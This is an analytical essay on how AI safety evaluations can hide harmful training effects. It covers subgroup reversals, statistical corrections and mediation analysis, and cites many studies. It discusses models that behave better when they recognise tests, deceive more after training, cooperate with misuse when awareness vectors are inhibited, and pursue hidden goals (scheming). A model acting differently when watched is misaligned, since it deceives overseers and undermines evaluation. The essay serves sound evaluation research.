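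| Its revision of its own draft (Self-Refinement) | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 | −2.3 |
| Its answer with its own score attached (Self-Rewarding) | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| **All five methods above** | −9.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +4.2 | −1.8 |
| The same answer despite the cue (BCT) | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 | −17.3 |
| The same internal activations despite the cue (ACT) | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 | −11.0 |

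A developer who pooled the four faults into one misalignment score would report that Self-Rewarding had no effect, although sycophancy rose by six points and the other three faults fell. Across the five answer-generating methods, the pooled score would improve slightly, by 1.8 points, if the four faults counted equally. It would not change if sycophancy made up 47% of the score.

Self-Rewarding's effect on sycophancy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points over about 25 runs and a standard error of 2.8. Applying the Gail and Simon test to the four faults gives a smaller sum of 4.7, just below the critical value of 5.43. The evidence that this one method moves the faults in opposite directions is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

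Because of this variation, Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which a fault decreased. Across all seven methods, that share was 63% for reward hacking, 72% for emergent misalignment, 50% for spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy. The remaining runs did not necessarily get worse, since they include any with no change. Before consistency training, the sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average, and any model that already agreed every time could not have become worse.

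The average change in sycophancy hides a difference between base models. The five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-trained version of the same model. The average over all five small models was +4.2, so the four models other than the plain Llama must have averaged close to zero. The size of the increase in sycophancy from consistency training may therefore be due mostly to one base model.

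At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking instead rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell by 22.2. Africa and Mani rightly call the results at this scale exploratory, because the ten runs for each fault came from only two faulty models trained with a single seed.

A control run helps explain the opposite signs. When the models were trained on their own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Further training on the model's own text may account for much of the improvement in reward hacking, and selecting among answers may account for some of the rise in sycophancy. But in direct comparisons, only Multi-View produced significantly more sycophancy than the control (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

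BCT and ACT produced very large improvements, but the models then scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. Some of the models may have stopped hacking rewards because they had lost most of their general ability.

### Bias that falls on one test and rises on another

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) built the groups into its design, using 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes, some explicit and some implicit. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. An implicit prompt asks the model to match the words itself. The researchers compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the released Instruct version, which has the same pretraining plus alignment training.

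| Prompts | Unbiased score | Base model | Aligned model | Change in distance from unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% | −41.5 points |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% | +27.3 points |

An unbiased model would reject every explicit stereotype but match the implicit words at random, so the two ideal scores differ. Alignment moved the model much closer to the ideal on explicit prompts and much further from it on implicit ones. Both changes are more than seven standard errors from zero, so the Gail and Simon test would easily confirm that they differ in sign. But a bias test with about 60% implicit prompts would have shown no change.

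Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to treat "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours, and they suggest that this kept its safeguards from activating. When they replaced these words with names associated with Black and white people, the implicit score was 38.5%. A test that used only names would have missed the increase.

The comparison covers one pair of models, and "alignment" here means everything the developer did after pretraining, including teaching the model to follow instructions. The base model may also have scored 49.6% on explicit prompts because it had never learned to answer such questions and was responding almost at random. If so, explicit bias improved less than the scores suggest. Neither point explains the rise in implicit bias.

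### Single prompts that move the wrong way

Steering vectors are a useful comparison because they change a model's behaviour without training. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal activations while it answers, for example to make it more honest. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. They built the vectors from seven types of prompt and measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between the desired answer and the alternative.

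All seven types shifted the preference in the desired direction on average, but they shifted it the opposite way on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the type. Random word choice cannot explain this, because the researchers read the preference directly from the model's output scores instead of sampling answers. However, these percentages include tiny shifts, and a shift in preference does not always change the model's answer. The result also comes from one older model.

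The share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. Braun and colleagues could partly predict this share from the training examples alone. Steering was more reliable when the examples of a behaviour all pointed in similar directions inside the model. A measurement like this would be a good basis for grouping because an evaluator can take it before seeing any test results.

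### A reported reversal between languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reported that a safety intervention reduced harm in English and increased it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". If alignment training had this effect, an average over the two languages could hide a serious harm, so the study's design is worth examining closely.

In each simulation, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility whose authority figure became increasingly coercive. The intervention was an extra instruction, always in English, telling some or all of the copies to refuse harmful acts and protect others. A program scored each conversation for "collective pathology" by counting keywords and formatting. The score rises with sexual terms and with private thoughts, which the copies write in brackets or between asterisks, and falls with protective terms.

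With 15 simulations in each condition, giving the instruction to all ten copies lowered the score by 1.8 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.8 in Japanese (p = 0.038). Taken alone, these figures would pass the Gail and Simon test. However, Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but says in the methods section that this one was exploratory and that the reversal was unexpected. Fukui also reports standardising the scores within each combination of language and condition, which cannot be right because it would have made every average zero.

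A larger study covered 16 languages with 1,174 simulations. In its first stage, the score rose in eight languages and fell in eight. Fukui then grouped the languages by the direction of this change and preregistered a test of whether the instruction worked differently in the two groups. It did, but in the group where it had supposedly backfired, the effect was close to zero and not significant. The larger study therefore supports a difference in the size of the effect, with the instruction helping in some languages and doing little in others. The main analysis overstates even this difference because it included the simulations that had defined the groups. Sexual and protective terms changed in much the same way in both groups, so the difference came entirely from the private thoughts written in brackets, and writing more of these is doubtful evidence of harm.

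Fukui repeated the Japanese and English comparison with two other models. In both, the score fell in English and did not rise in Japanese, though the English drop was significant only for GPT-4o-mini. This is only weak evidence against the reversal, because the instruction failed to increase protective language in these models. The four studies give good reason to group results by language in future evaluations, but they do not show that alignment training backfires in Japanese.

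### The objection that enough groups will always disagree

A sceptic can object that anyone who looks at enough groups will find some that gain and some that lose. The objection is stronger for a null result, because if the average effect on a test is exactly zero, any division of the prompts into two groups gives one gain and one loss, unless both are exactly zero. The company with 500 prompts could split them by whether they contain an odd or even number of letters, and would almost certainly find that its training had helped one group and harmed the other.

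Chance can also produce large differences between groups. Suppose the company divides its 500 prompts into ten topics of 50, and the training has no real effect on any topic. The standard error for each topic is √(0.12/50), or 4.9 points. On average, the best topic will seem to gain about seven points and the worst to lose about seven. Medical researchers illustrated this in 1988 by dividing the patients in ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra and clearly beneficial to everyone else.

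The objection holds for opposite signs alone, but evaluators can tell a real reversal from an accidental one in several ways. One is preregistration: publishing the groups, the expected direction of each effect and the planned test before collecting the data. The company could not then switch to odd and even letters after seeing the results. It may still explore other groups if it labels them as exploratory.

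A correction for multiple comparisons accounts for the number of groups tested. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Africa and Mani made 28 tests, one for each combination of seven methods and four faults, so they required a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Thirteen results were below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and six met the stricter threshold. Four of the six were decreases in reward hacking or emergent misalignment from BCT and ACT. The other two were for Self-Confidence and ACT, which reduced sycophancy in a low share of runs. ACT therefore has significant results in both directions, though the test treats runs on the same base model as independent. The critical values of the Gail and Simon test already rise with the number of groups. Neither method accounts for groupings that researchers tried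 but did not report.

Shrinkage corrects the estimates themselves. It moves each group's effect towards the overall average, and further when the noise is large compared with the real differences between groups:

shrunken effect = D̄ + (Dᵢ − D̄) × V/(V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the true effects, which an evaluator can estimate by subtracting the noise variance, s², from the variance of the observed effects. If the ten topics' observed effects had a standard deviation of seven points, their variance would be 49. Noise accounts for about 24 of this, which leaves about 25 for V. A topic with an observed loss of ten points would then have an estimated loss of about five. If the observed variance were 24 or less, the estimate of V would be zero and every topic's estimated effect would be the overall average. Shrinkage gives better estimates across many groups, but it can understate the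 harm to a small group that really is different, so a report should also give the unshrunken effects.

The most convincing reply is to replicate the result on prompts that weren't used to find the groups. For the mathematics skill, that would mean collecting new questions with and without the recurring option and checking whether the gains and losses return. Africa and Mani ran a partial replication in which an external model chose the training answers. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 points and sycophancy rose by 1.5. Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 runs. This extends the pattern to another method, but they used the same kinds of faulty model and the same tests.

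An evaluator who cannot collect new prompts can split the existing ones at random, search one half for groups and test those groups on the other half. This avoids testing the groups on the same prompts used to find them, but it doubles the variance of each estimate. A claim about the training method also requires training runs with new random seeds. Grouping prompts cannot reveal effects that cancel out within each prompt.

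## Separating causal paths that push in opposite directions

An intervention can also have two opposite effects on the same prompt. The standard example comes from a 1976 paper by Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. Pregnancy also raises that risk, so the pill lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects are equally large, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who do not.

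### Opposing paths and differences between people

The pill can affect thrombosis in two ways within a single population, which is different from harming some women and protecting others. Weinberger argues in *Path-Specific Effects* that philosophers who debated the example confused the two. Nancy Cartwright wanted to hold pregnancy fixed for the women whose pregnancy status the pill had not changed, which made the pill's overall effect an average over different kinds of women. Eells rejected both her account and the idea that the pill affects thrombosis in two ways within any one population.

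On Weinberger's account, both effects can occur in the same woman. The chemical raises her risk and the avoided pregnancy lowers it. We define the effect along one path by asking what would happen to her if the pill acted only along that path, which requires no comparison with other women. Women may also differ in how strongly they respond, but that is a separate question.

The two kinds of cancellation need different checks. If the pill harms carriers of some gene and protects everyone else, dividing the women by gene will reveal both effects. But if the two paths balance in every woman, the pill will appear to have no effect in any subgroup.

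### Direct and indirect effects

Pregnancy is a mediator here, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Write M(1) for the value the mediator takes with the intervention and M(0) for its value without. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the intervention has the value x (1 for present, 0 for absent) and the mediator has the value m. Weinberger adopts definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave in 2001:

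- The **total effect** is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). It compares taking the pill with not taking it and lets pregnancy follow its natural course both times.
- The **controlled direct effect** is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). It compares the same two options with pregnancy forced to one value m, for instance if nobody is pregnant.
- The **natural direct effect** is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The woman takes the pill, but her pregnancy status stays what it would have been without it.
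- The **natural indirect effect** is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). She does not take the pill, but her pregnancy status becomes what it would have been with it.

There is one controlled direct effect for every value of the mediator, so a report has to say which one it gives.

In the simplest model, the mediator equals *a* times the intervention plus noise, and the outcome equals *b* times the mediator plus *c* times the intervention plus noise. The direct effect is *c*, the indirect effect is *ab*, and the total effect is *ab* + *c*. When *ab* and *c* have opposite signs, which statisticians call inconsistent mediation, the total effect is zero if *c* = −*ab*.

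### A model that recognises more of its tests

Evaluation awareness could act as a mediator of this kind. In a third invented example, a company trains a model to deceive users less often. The training instead makes the model somewhat more willing to deceive, but it also makes the model better at noticing tests, and the model deceives less often when it notices one.

| | Before training | After training |
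|---|---|---|
| Prompts that the model recognises as tests | 25% | 50% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises the test | 5% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not | 25% | 30% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 20% | 20% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two above it: 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25 = 20 before training, and 0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 30 = 20 after. Combining the new behaviour with the old rate of recognition isolates the direct effect, and combining the old behaviour with the new rate isolates the indirect effect.

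natural direct effect = (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30) − 20 = +5 points

natural indirect effect = (0.50 × 5 + 0.50 × 25) − 20 = −5 points

The model has become worse for its users, even though the evaluation shows no change. If ordinary users' requests never look like tests, misbehaviour in real use has risen from 25% to 30%. This increase of 5 percentage points is the controlled direct effect with recognition set to "no", and it is the most important number here for a developer who cares about real use.

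The checks described so far could all miss this. Suppose the percentages in the table apply to each prompt separately, so the model recognises any given prompt on a quarter of attempts before training and on half afterwards. Every prompt then has a misbehaviour rate of 20% both before and after training. Testing more prompts would only confirm that the average is unchanged, the excess churn would be zero, and no grouping of the prompts would reveal a difference.

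The two effects add up to the total because the training raises misbehaviour by five points whether or not the model recognises the test. When the direct effect depends on the mediator, the training and the mediator interact, and the two effects no longer add up to the total. Suppose that after training the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 40% of the time when it does not. The measured rate is still 20%, so the total effect is zero. But the natural direct effect is now +10 points and the natural indirect effect is still −5, which add up to +5.

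Weinberger explains how to make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The natural direct effect measures the new behaviour's effect at the old rate of recognition, which is +10 points here. The matching indirect effect measures the effect of the change in recognition once the new behaviour is in place. That change lowers the score from 30 to 20, which cancels the +10. If recognition changes first, it contributes −5 points and the new behaviour then contributes +5. Both calculations are correct, so when there is an interaction, the amount that cancelled has no single value. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the controlled direct effects, which are −5 points on recognised tests and +15 on the rest.

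### Measuring how much cancels

Researchers often summarise mediation with the proportion mediated, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten units and six of them come through weight loss, the proportion mediated is 60%. In the example above it would be −5/0, which is undefined. Even a little sampling noise could swing the ratio widely, because a measured total effect of +0.1 points would give −50 and one of −0.1 would give +50.

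Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each, with a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38. The true proportion mediated was −19, but the estimates ranged from about −13,800 to +24,300. As an alternative they propose the degree of suppression:

degree of suppression = 1 − |TE|/(|DE| + |IE|)

TE, DE and IE are the total, direct and indirect effects, and the vertical bars denote absolute values. The result is 0 if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the same simulation, the true value was 0.97, and the estimates ranged from 0.65 to 1.00.

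Their real example is ATLAS, a randomised trial of a programme to keep high-school football players from using anabolic steroids. The programme worked, lowering the players' intention to use steroids by 0.139 on the trial's scale. However, it also increased the number of reasons they had for using steroids, and players with more reasons had stronger intentions. The indirect effect through reasons was +0.042 and the direct effect was −0.181. The degree of suppression is

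1 − 0.139/(0.181 + 0.042) = 0.38

so 38% of the combined size of the two effects cancelled out. The proportion mediated is −0.30, which is not a proportion of anything. The result suggests a possible improvement to the programme: if the designers could keep its other parts and stop it from supplying reasons, it might work better. A null result with a high degree of suppression would suggest the same kind of repair.

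The degree of suppression doesn't measure the size of the effects. Direct and indirect effects of +0.1 and −0.1 points have a suppression of 1, just like effects of +20 and −20. If neither path has an effect, both estimates are noise and the formula can return anything from 0 to 1. Developers should therefore report the degree of suppression only alongside the two effects and their confidence intervals.

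The degree of suppression also depends on which paths the analyst separates. Sium and colleagues imagine a treatment that raises a risk by 0.60 through blood pressure, lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation and raises it by 0.10 directly. The total effect is 0.15 and the degree of suppression is 0.88. An analyst who treated blood pressure and inflammation as a single mediator would find an indirect effect of +0.05, in the same direction as the direct effect, and would calculate zero suppression. A low value therefore doesn't rule out effects that cancel each other.

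### Why the total effect is the wrong first test

A long-standing rule in psychology would have prevented the analysis of the invented example. In 1986 Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out a series of tests for mediation, the first of which is whether the total effect is significant. If it is not, the reasoning goes, there is nothing to mediate. *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that some methodologists suspend the rule when they expect opposing paths and others would drop it altogether, but that it remains part of standard guidelines in several disciplines.

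The rule fails when the paths oppose each other. Han and colleagues prove that it can also wrongly reject mediation when there is no direct effect. Suppose that in the simple additive model *a* and *b* are both 0.3, *c* is zero, and the intervention and both noise terms have a variance of 1. With 200 observations, the estimates of *a* and *b* will each lie about 4.2 standard errors from zero, so both are easy to detect. The total effect is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is small compared with the other variation in the outcome. It is about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

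A developer with a null result should therefore estimate the paths separately, though one path may be much harder to measure than another. In the invented example, suppose the company runs 500 prompts once on each version and the two sets of answers are independent. The 95% interval for the indirect effect would be about −5 ± 1.9 points, because the rise in recognition and its association with better behaviour are both clear in the data. The interval for the direct effect, which harms users, would be about +5 ± 5.5 points, which includes zero. The company would need about 1,250 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the direct effect.

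### Common causes of the mediator and the outcome

These calculations assume that recognising a test is what makes the model behave better. The four percentages in the invented example cannot establish this, because a quite different story produces exactly the same figures:

| Kind of prompt | Share of the test | Recognised before | Recognised after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
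| Obvious tests | 25% | yes | yes | 5% |
| Less obvious tests | 25% | no | yes | 15% |
| Realistic prompts | 50% | no | no | 30% |

Before training, the model recognises only the obvious tests and misbehaves on 5% of them. It misbehaves on (25 × 15 + 50 × 30)/75, or 25%, of the other prompts. After training, it recognises the first two kinds of prompt, and misbehaves on 10% of those and 30% of the rest. These rates match the earlier example, but here the training has not changed behaviour on any prompt, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. The model misbehaves less on the more obvious tests whether or not it recognises them, and the training only taught it to recognise more tests.

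In this version, how realistic a prompt looks affects both the mediator and the outcome. The most important assumption in mediation analysis is that every such common cause has been measured. Randomly assigning the training does not guarantee this, because the mediator itself was not randomly assigned. The ATLAS trial has the same weakness, because researchers randomised the programme, but a player already drawn to steroids might both list more reasons to use them and have stronger intentions to do so.

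Evaluation awareness and a model's behavior almost certainly share a common cause. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness caused by the artificial environment from awareness caused by the task. Many of the institute's tests involve high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models, so the task alone gives a model reason to suspect a test. A high-stakes task may also make a model more careful, whether or not it suspects a test.

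Comparing repeated attempts at the same prompt controls for any common cause in the prompt, but not for one that varies between attempts, such as a chance turn in the reasoning that makes the model both more suspicious and more cautious.

A common cause of the mediator and the outcome can also lie on the direct path. Weinberger points out that nobody has to know what lies on that path, but nothing on it may affect the mediator. Suppose safety training makes a model read its instructions more carefully, and careful reading both helps it recognize the test and prevents mistakes. An analyst would then credit recognition with benefits that came from careful reading. Measuring careful reading and adjusting for it does not fully solve the problem, because the training itself changed how carefully the model reads.

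The analysis also assumes that the mediator comes before the outcome. A model that has already decided to refuse may mention afterwards that the request looked like a test, and the remark would then be a result of the refusal.

Finally, errors in measuring the mediator distort both effects. If a detector missed a random half of the cases in which the invented model recognised a test, the estimated indirect effect would shrink from −5 to about −2 points and the direct effect from +5 to about +1.7. The company would conclude that only small effects had cancelled out. Errors of this size are realistic for a detector that only reads what the model writes. In automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model had not mentioned it. Anthropic detected the rest with a tool that translates the model's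 internal activations into short descriptions and can itself make mistakes.

### Setting the mediator

The most reliable way to separate the two explanations is to control recognition instead of just observing it. If the company could stop both versions of its model from recognising any test, misbehaviour would rise from 25% before training to 30% afterwards under the first explanation, and stay at 20% under the second. Fixing the mediator, recognition, prevents any common cause of recognition and misbehaviour, known or unknown, from affecting it.

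The simplest method is to tell the model whether it is in a test, but this does not always work. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models were told in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that they were talking to real users, but they still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. If the company's instruction failed as often, a comparison "without recognition" would still contain much of the indirect effect.

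The wording of the instruction also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a certain marker in its answers when it takes itself to be in an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. After adding any such instruction, developers should therefore measure again how often the model recognizes evaluations, just as they should check that training had its intended effect.

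Telling a model that a scenario is not a test may also suggest to it that nobody will check its work, which might make it misbehave more even if it had never suspected a test.

The alternative is to change the model's internal activations directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to three reasoning models, using 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. With an added steering vector that pointed from ordinary contexts towards evaluation-like ones, the models mentioned being tested more often, but the steering broke down at large strengths. In the experiment with the marker, steering vectors also worked less well than a plain instruction.

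Developers can observe a combination that medical researchers cannot, since nobody can give a woman the pill along with the pregnancy status she would have had without it. They can run the untrained version of a language model on a prompt, record the activations that carry the mediator, and insert them into the trained version as it answers the same prompt. This technique, called activation patching, produces Y(1, M(0)) almost literally. It assumes that the same activations mean the same thing in both versions, which may be false. Anthropic studied individual features (internal patterns that each seem to stand for one concept) in Claude Mythos Preview and found that their effects on behaviour often changed during post-training.

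### How artificial internal states can mislead

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such interventions often put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. In their simplest proof, a model's natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, with one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top. A patch that combines the first state's horizontal position with the second's vertical position produces a state *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. They also tested three common methods on real networks, and all three produced states measurably different from the natural ones.

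Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later parts of the network. Others can activate pathways that the model never normally uses, and the resulting behaviour may seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. A departure can also change behaviour in situations that the researcher did not test. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, so a patch that is good enough to show that a layer carries some information may still misrepresent how the layer uses it.

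Steering can depart far from the simple additive model, as another of Anthropic's experiments shows. Claude Mythos Preview had a feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one transcript, the model was about to search a computer for passwords and other credentials. Steering against the feature made the search less likely, and the model went about its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also made the search less likely, but it did so by making the model refuse more often. In some other settings, moderate steering towards the feature increased misconduct, while stronger steering reduced it by causing refusals. No single coefficient *b* could describe this mediator, and a researcher who tried only one steering strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the sign of its effect.

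Researchers can test an internal intervention at several strengths, keep them low enough that the model still writes normally, and compare the effect with that of random vectors. This comparison measures how much disturbance alone changes behaviour, but it cannot rule out an unusual pathway that only the chosen direction activates. The best support for the intervention's result is therefore an ordinary prompt that changes the same mediator and has the same effect, since the two methods are unlikely to share the same fault.

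### What is known about evaluation awareness

For evaluation awareness to hide a harmful effect of training, the training would have to make models more aware that they are being evaluated, that awareness would have to improve their behaviour, and the improvement would have to offset a real deterioration. Some evidence supports the first two conditions.

Models differ in how often they notice tests. In its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, however, mentioned it about as often as previous models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* traces much of the internal representation of being tested to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a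 model learns from example answers.

Steering experiments provide the best evidence in these reports that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic inhibited three vectors in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it inhibited random vectors built from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Inhibiting the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, most clearly its cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

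This experiment measures only the second link, from awareness to behaviour, in a single model. The indirect effect of training also depends on how much the training increased awareness. If it increased the rate of awareness by two percentage points, even a strong effect of awareness on behaviour would barely change the average score.

Recognising an evaluation may not always improve behaviour either. Anthropic had another model search the internal activations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1, in transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some transcripts, Mythos appeared to think it was being evaluated, did not mention it and behaved well. In others, it appeared to think the environment was fake and a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Anthropic does not report how often each pattern occurred, and the flagged transcripts were not a representative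 sample. But if recognition makes a model more careful on some prompts and less careful on others, its average effect could be small even if its effects on individual prompts are large.

Evidence is missing for the third step. Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden goals while appearing to comply. The training reduced covert misbehaviour, so this was not a null result. They also found that the training made models more aware of being tested, and that this awareness itself reduced covert misbehaviour. The indirect effect therefore added to the measured reduction, which probably exaggerates the improvement in situations that do not look like tests. To produce a null result, the same indirect effect would have to be cancelled by a direct effect that increased misbehaviour, and none of these studies reports such an effect.

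Evaluation awareness appears to be much rarer in real use than in tests. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Mythos Preview for programming, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any internal sign of it. Anthropic cautions that the model might wrongly suspect a test more often in real situations with higher stakes. If these figures are typical, a model's behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test is a better guide to deployment than its average over the whole test, whether or not that average changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says readers should interpret the absence of failures in its tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic judged that awareness has so far had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour.

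### Opposing changes inside a model

Training can also change a model's individual components in opposing ways. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text in a pair over the other. They used it to make four models, all small by today's standards, less likely to write toxic text. Inside each model, they found a direction that distinguished toxic from harmless text and measured how far each neuron pushed along it before and after training. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity after training and the rest pushed more, but the net result was a large reduction in the push towards toxicity.

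The near-even split is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems, because about half the neurons would have moved each way if training had nudged them all at random. A push along an internal direction also does not necessarily change what the model writes.

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to bring the analysis closer to behaviour. They took each model from before DPO and set selected neurons to their average values after DPO, which approximates the natural indirect effect through those neurons. They first patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, and then four groups that together included only neurons whose push towards toxicity had fallen. The scores come from a classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

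| Model | Untrained | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, which refutes an earlier theory that DPO works mainly by reducing their activation. The last column shows that in GPT-2 and Mistral, patching only the helpful changes reduced toxicity more than DPO did, as expected if the remaining changes pushed it back up. In Llama and Gemma, patching reduced it slightly less than DPO did. The patched models also did worse than the DPO models on a measure of general text quality, so some of the extra reduction may be a side effect of damage to the model. The patch also used one average value for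 all prompts, whereas a natural indirect effect requires the value the mediator would take for each prompt. Weinberger notes that populations with the same average value of a mediator can have different path effects.

Cancellation looks stronger in *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of political bias in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the Instruct version, which has been through alignment training. Tam used tweets by members of the US Congress to find an internal direction that separated Republican from Democratic text, then measured where 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", fell along it in each version. In the Instruct version, about 34 features per sentence pushed towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed towards the Democratic side by 0.191. These pushes nearly cancelled out, and the text was politically balanced.

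By the formula above, the degree of suppression would be 1 − 0.041/0.423, or 0.90. But these numbers measure how parts of one finished model add up, not the effects of training, and the base version might have had similar opposing contributions. To call this inconsistent mediation, one would have to show that alignment training changed both sets of features and that each change alone would have altered the text.

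An internal score on the "Republican" side of the scale may reflect the layout of the answers rather than their politics. The largest contributor to the remaining Republican lean was a feature that responded to numbered lists, citations and a formal style, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. The Instruct version writes in that style on nearly every subject.

Tam also steered both versions along five features and along the full political direction, on 12 prompts. In Tam's examples, the base version adopted the politics of the amplified feature, while the Instruct version kept to balanced descriptions. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the path from the model's political representations to its text. The identical shifts in the internal score are weak evidence for this, because adding the same vector to both versions must shift the score by the same amount. The difference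 in the text is better evidence, although Tam gives only examples, not a measured rate.

Still, "cut" is too strong. In earlier work that Tam cites, amplifying the full political direction in the same Instruct version reversed its stance on some questions. The path from representation to text evidently still exists, even though ordinary prompts and the five weaker features did not activate it. A test with the original 84 sentences would have produced only neutral answers.

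## Deciding whether cancellation is a coincidence or a product of training

Opposing effects cancel only if they are about equally large. If this happens only by coincidence, it is probably rare, and a developer who finds no change in a well-measured score can usually conclude that the training had no effect on what the score measures. That conclusion is much weaker if something in the way developers build models makes the effects balance.

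### From an unchanged score to no effect

The argument that an unchanged score means no effect has three premises:

1. There is no confounding, and nobody chose which models to compare because of their scores.
2. There are enough data to conclude that the score really is independent of the training, and not just that the test missed a difference.
3. Faithfulness holds, so variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. In the simplest case, as Papineau (2025) puts it in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, quantities that are not correlated are not causally linked.

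A matched control arm supports the premise about confounding, and a passed equivalence test partly supports the premise about data. Faithfulness is harder to support, because the data would look the same whether the training had no effect or two effects that cancelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule that researchers should prefer a causal structure that implies the independence they observe to one that only allows it.

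Faithfulness rules out cancellation between units as well as between paths. Papineau repeats Pearl's example of a bell that rings if two fair coins show the same face. Each coin affects the bell, but neither is correlated with it. If the second coin lands heads with probability *p*, the bell rings with probability *p* when the first coin shows heads and 1 − *p* when it shows tails. The first coin's average effect is then 2*p* − 1, which is zero only if the second coin is fair. Likewise, the gains and losses of the company with 100 prompts cancelled only because exactly half of its prompts were dangerous.

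### The defence that exact cancellation has probability zero

In the simple additive model, the total effect is *ab* + *c*, which is zero only if *c* = −*ab*. Suppose *a* and *b* are fixed and *c* could be any number between −1 and 1. Only one of these infinitely many values would produce a cancellation, so a random draw has probability zero of hitting it. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to hitting a line on a dartboard with an infinitely thin dart. According to the philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Weinberger cites, the argument works if each causal strength varies continuously even when the others are known.

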